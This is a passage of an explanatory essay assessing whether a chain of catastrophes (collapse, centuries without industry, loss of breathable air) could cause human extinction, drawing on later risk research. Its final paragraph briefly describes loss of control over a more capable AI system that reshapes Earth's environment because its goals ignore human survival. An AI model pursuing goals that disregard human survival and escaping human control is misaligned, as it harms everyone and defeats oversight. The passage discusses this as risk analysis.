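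A narrative also covers very few of the possible scenarios. Ten hazards can form 720 sequences of three, and a short paper has room for perhaps one or two. Good-story bias may influence the choice.

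## What later research says about each link

McLaughlin and Beck (2025), in *Managing and mitigating future public health risks* (published in *Risk Analysis*), cite Tonn and MacGregor's paper for one of three forms that an existential catastrophe can take: a single decisive event, several events at once, or a singular chain of events. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, read the paper as finding that a series of catastrophes can't easily cause extinction unless one of them is decisive. They find this reasoning compelling but warn that unprecedented catastrophes are hard to assess.

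The two uses are compatible, since a chain can still lead to extinction if one of its links is decisive. Research on each link gives some idea of how hard it would be for a chain to lead to extinction.

### Surviving the collapse

Luisa Rodriguez, in research funded by the Forethought Foundation, asked whether a collapse of civilization would lead fairly directly to extinction, within about a generation. Her answers cover three cases:

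| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure, nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Wrecked infrastructure, worse nuclear winter, biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |

Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

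Existing supplies would feed billions of people for a year at most, and Rodriguez expects violent competition for them. But 800,000 people could live on what remained for a decade or more, limited mainly by how fast it spoiled. In that time they could learn to farm, fish and hunt. Some would already know how to farm, since one to two billion people live by subsistence farming today. In models of nuclear winter after a war between the United States and Russia, temperatures fall by 10 to 30°C in the Northern Hemisphere but by 5 to 10°C in the Southern, where some farming could continue. The worst of the cooling would pass within about ten years.

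The other part of the argument is about the number of groups. If the 800,000 survivors live in 800 groups of 1,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that they all do is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about one in 3,000. With 80 groups of 10,000, the chance rises to 45%, but Rodriguez thinks 99% is far too pessimistic for groups that large. If each group's chance of dying out is 90%, the chance of extinction is about one in 5,000.

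These calculations assume that each group's fate is independent of the others'. That is reasonable for a drought or a local epidemic, but wrong for a change in the atmosphere. If there is a 1% chance of an event that suffocates everyone, the chance of extinction is at least 1%, whether there are 80 groups or 80,000.

Rodriguez also leaves out a second catastrophe and centuries of stagnation, which make up most of the 2009 scenario, so her conclusions don't refute it. A risk that looks small for one generation can become large over many. For example, a 1% chance of extinction in each of 38 generations gives a 32% chance overall. But the risk would stay at 1% only if the danger continued, and a growing population would normally become safer. Rodriguez's estimates are also rough. She spent only an hour or two on several of the questions and describes the work as a first step.

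### Centuries without industry

Baum and colleagues follow the survivors for much longer. They report estimates ranging from 150 to 40,000 people for the smallest population likely to last for many generations, though some biologists reject the idea of a fixed minimum. Bands of perhaps 70 people may have founded the populations of the Americas and Polynesia. McLaughlin and Beck cite a genetic study by Hu and colleagues, which estimates that humanity's ancestors fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals and stayed near that level for 117,000 years. If that is right, a tiny population without industry lasted more than 100 times as long as Tonn and MacGregor's whole scenario. But those ancestors had grown up with the skills they needed, which many survivors of a modern collapse would lack.

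Where people survive could matter as much as how many survive. A community confined to a remote island might last for generations and then die out in a storm, a feud or a famine it caused itself. Baum and colleagues doubt that such a population could avoid a fatal disaster for thousands of years. Survivors on a continent would have room to spread out and multiply, and most people now live on or near continents.

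Farming would probably survive or return. People would remember that it works and could learn how from libraries, and modern crops yield far more than the wild plants that the first farmers started with. But damaged soils, depleted phosphate deposits and an atmosphere full of greenhouse gases would make farming harder. If survivors lost farming and failed to restart it quickly, Baum and colleagues think they might have to wait for the climate to cool to something like the conditions in which farming first arose, around 10,000 years ago. That could easily take longer than the period the scenario covers.

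Industry arose independently only once, in Britain. China, Greece, India and Rome had learning and large trading networks but never industrialized on their own. Historians have credited Britain's costly labor, cheap energy, scientific culture and institutions. If industry needed all of these together, survivors might never industrialize again, particularly since the most accessible coal and ores are gone. They would, however, have rivers for power and refined metal in ruined cities. Baum and colleagues tentatively judge that once industry is lost, recovery and permanent loss have comparable probabilities.

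This research supports part of the second block well. Survivors could plausibly spend the rest of the millennium without industry, and so face an environmental disaster with few tools. The research gives less support to the block's further loss of population, because a farming population can stay poor for a thousand years and still grow.

### Natural hazards and a weakened society

Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, sets out how researchers turn humanity's 200,000-year record of surviving natural hazards into a probability. When something hasn't happened in *n* periods, one formula puts its chance in each period at

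*P* = 1/(3*n*).

Humanity's 200 millennia without extinction give an estimated extinction risk of about 0.2% per millennium. Baum thinks this figure is of little use for estimating today's risks, because modern civilization is so different from the earlier societies it is based on. A solar storm like the one that disrupted telegraphs in 1859 would have done practically no harm in the Stone Age, but today it could disrupt power grids, pipelines and satellites. Estimates of how often such storms occur range from once a century to once in 500 years. A disease that once wiped out an isolated band and left no trace for archaeologists could now spread by air travel.

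An object from space too small to threaten humanity could still lead to a nuclear war if a government mistook its explosion for an attack. Baum has documented seven occasions between 1990 and 2018 when a collision between Earth and a small object from space prompted some sort of military reaction.

All this makes the first block easier to start than the long record suggests, but it affects the third much less. Once people have lost their power grids and airlines, their vulnerabilities are more like those of the people who survived the last 200,000 years. Baum imagines a future population with no subsistence farmers, hit by a collapse that only subsistence farmers could survive. That danger is greatest immediately after the collapse, because anyone still alive several centuries later would come from a community that had learned to feed itself. Depleted resources and a warmer climate might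 make their lives harder than their distant ancestors' were, so 0.2% could be too low, but an ordinary natural hazard still seems unlikely to be the final event.

### Losing the oxygen

The outline of *A Singular Chain of Events* doesn't say what makes everyone suffocate, but the obvious cause is the atmosphere losing its oxygen. Martin, McKenna and Livina (2016), in *The human physiological impact of global deoxygenation*, report that oxygen is declining by about 4 parts per million a year, as measured by a network of stations that the Scripps Institution runs. *Stealing the breath of life*, a commentary in Pearls and Irritations that includes measurements from Cape Grim in Australia up to 2024, gives the same rate. Burning fossil fuels and many industrial processes use up oxygen.

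At that rate, oxygen would fall from 20.95% of the air to about 20.55% in a thousand years. For someone at sea level, this would be like moving about 160 metres uphill.

Martin and colleagues base their estimate of the human limit on the highest places where people have settled. La Rinconada in Peru, at 5,100 metres, has about 30,000 inhabitants, though nobody knows whether they have enough children to sustain the population without newcomers. Quilcha, an abandoned mining village in Chile, stood at 5,340 metres, where each breath contains slightly more than half as much oxygen as at sea level. At the present rate of decline, oxygen at sea level would take roughly 25,000 years to fall that low.

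Fitting a parabola to the measurements gives a much faster projection, because the decline keeps accelerating. On this curve, oxygen reaches the human limit in about 3,600 years and zero in about 4,400. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that the model is mathematical rather than geophysical. It extends a few decades of data over several millennia and includes no process that would keep the decline accelerating after fossil fuels run out. They also report the opposing view, in which oxygen falls by only a fraction of a percent in 4,400 years. Even the parabola is too slow for Tonn and MacGregor's scenario. If the decline starts at today's rate and reaches the limit in 3,600 years, oxygen falls by only about one percentage point in the first thousand.

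Martin and colleagues cite an estimate that plankton produce about 70% of atmospheric oxygen, and a 2015 model by Sekerci and Petrovskii that raises the possibility that severe warming would stop this production. But even if all photosynthesis stopped, people would starve long before they had trouble breathing, because the atmosphere holds about 1.2 million billion tonnes of oxygen. Living things, soils and organic matter dissolved in the sea hold very roughly 4,000 billion tonnes of carbon, and each tonne of carbon needs 2.7 tonnes of oxygen to decay completely. If all of this matter rotted, the air would lose about 1% of its oxygen.

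Other routes to oxygen loss have similar problems. McLaughlin and Beck include an "anoxic event from oxygen depletion" in their table of global catastrophic risks and note that such events have accompanied periods of warming. However, the ancient anoxic events removed oxygen from seawater and left plenty in the air. Tonn suggested in 2007 that rapid cooling would expose the sea floor, which would then absorb oxygen. Ice ages have lowered the sea by about 120 metres, most recently some 20,000 years ago, and humans survived. Martin and colleagues write that atmospheric oxygen has stayed between about 15% and 35% over the past 540 million years. Baum expects the Earth to remain habitable for roughly another billion years, until the Sun becomes too warm.

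A slow loss of oxygen would also give people time to adapt. A gene variant that helps Tibetans live at high altitude is present in 87% of them but only 9% of Han Chinese, even though the two populations separated less than 3,000 years ago. If adaptation failed, the first signs would be dangerous pregnancies, small babies and lung disease. Martin and colleagues expect the species to end through a failure to reproduce, so its last member might well die of old age. People would suffocate only if the loss were both deep and sudden. At the equivalent of 7,620 metres, where there is less than 40% of the oxygen at sea level, someone who hasn't acclimatized has about four or five minutes of useful consciousness.

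Poisonous gas could suffocate people without using up the oxygen, but it would need a source big enough to contaminate the whole atmosphere. Unless Tonn and MacGregor had such a mechanism in mind, the third link is by far the weakest in the chain.

### Multiplying the links

Even if each of three links has a generous 10% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has only a 0.1% chance. Researchers multiply probabilities in the same way for less exotic disasters. Beard, Rowe and Fox's *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (2020) reviews 67 numerical claims about existential hazards, several of which involve chains. For example, an experiment on dangerous influenza viruses could cause a pandemic if a laboratory worker became infected and biosecurity then failed. Two research teams used this model for the same risk, and their estimates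 differed by a factor of more than ten million.

Multiplying the probabilities also multiplies their errors. If each of the three 10% figures could be three times too high or too low, the chain's probability could be anywhere from about 0.004% to 2.7%. Beard and colleagues point out that multiplying the extremes like this exaggerates the uncertainty, since all three figures are unlikely to be wrong by the full amount in the same direction. But nobody has measured any of Tonn and MacGregor's links to within a factor of three.

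People are also bad at judging chains by intuition. Beard and colleagues mention the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of rating two things together as more likely than one of them alone. Someone might put the chance of human extinction by the year 3000 at 1%, then hear a story about a plague, a lost civilization and unbreathable air, and put the chance of extinction by that route at 2%. Both figures can't be right, because the story is only one of the ways to go extinct. Adding details makes the story less likely, but it feels more likely because each detail supplies a reason for the next event.

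Even if any one chain is improbable, the total probability of extinction could be much higher, because many different chains could end the same way. If a hundred independent chains each had a 0.1% chance of causing extinction, the chance that at least one would do so is 9.5%. In the fault trees that engineers use to study accidents, an "and" gate combines the events within a chain by multiplying their probabilities, while an "or" gate combines alternative chains by roughly adding theirs.

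The strength of the reply depends on what the chains have in common. Suppose all hundred start with the same collapse, which has a 10% chance, and each then has an independent 1% chance of continuing to extinction. The total chance of extinction is 6.3%, and adding more chains can never raise it above 10%. The chains may also share a bottleneck near the end. Many sequences could destroy civilization, but if only a few kinds of event can kill scattered survivors, most of those sequences stop short of extinction.

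Counting the chains is difficult. In the scenario-based method that Tonn and Stiefel assessed, an expert imagines ways humanity could go extinct until few new ones come to mind, then judges what share of all possible futures they represent. Beard and colleagues found that nobody had yet implemented this method well.

### Combined causes in recent work

Researchers now pay more attention to combinations of dangers than they did in 2009. McLaughlin and Beck complain that slow environmental change and sudden catastrophe have been studied separately, although they interact. They compare the influenza pandemics of 1918 and 1889–92. The 1918 pandemic spread among populations worn down by the First World War and killed perhaps 3 to 5% of the world's people. The earlier one coincided with no such crisis and killed far fewer. The viruses may also have differed, so the war may not explain the whole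 gap. Even combined with the war, the 1918 pandemic left about 95% or more of people alive.

Their own most alarming scenario starts with a climatic disaster that sets off a pandemic, which then disrupts supplies of food and medicine. A further natural disaster could bring food shortages and widespread regional deprivation. The sequence is realistic in that Hurricane Maria alone caused shortages of intravenous saline in the United States in 2017, but it would fall far short of killing everyone.

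ÓhÉigeartaigh distinguishes the two outcomes more sharply. A world recovering from nuclear war might lack the resources to divert an asteroid, which is a small-scale version of Tonn and MacGregor's idea of unprepared survivors. Natural pandemics are very unlikely to be the main cause of extinction but could contribute to it. Engineered diseases, too, may be most likely to cause extinction in combination with other factors. Yet ÓhÉigeartaigh concludes that extinction remains "a very high bar", even for several of these threats together.

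The same distinction applies to artificial intelligence. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes three routes to catastrophe, two of which make familiar dangers worse: AI could make wars more destructive, or speed up biology and other sciences faster than governments can manage the risks. Either could cause a collapse that many people survive. The third is a loss of control over a system more capable than humans, which might, for instance, alter the Earth's environment on a large scale because its goals gave no weight to human survival. Such a change could reach every group of survivors at once, without centuries of regression first. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or an equally bad outcome. Because the question combined extinction with outcomes that people might live through, the survey doesn't show how many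 researchers expected nobody to be left.
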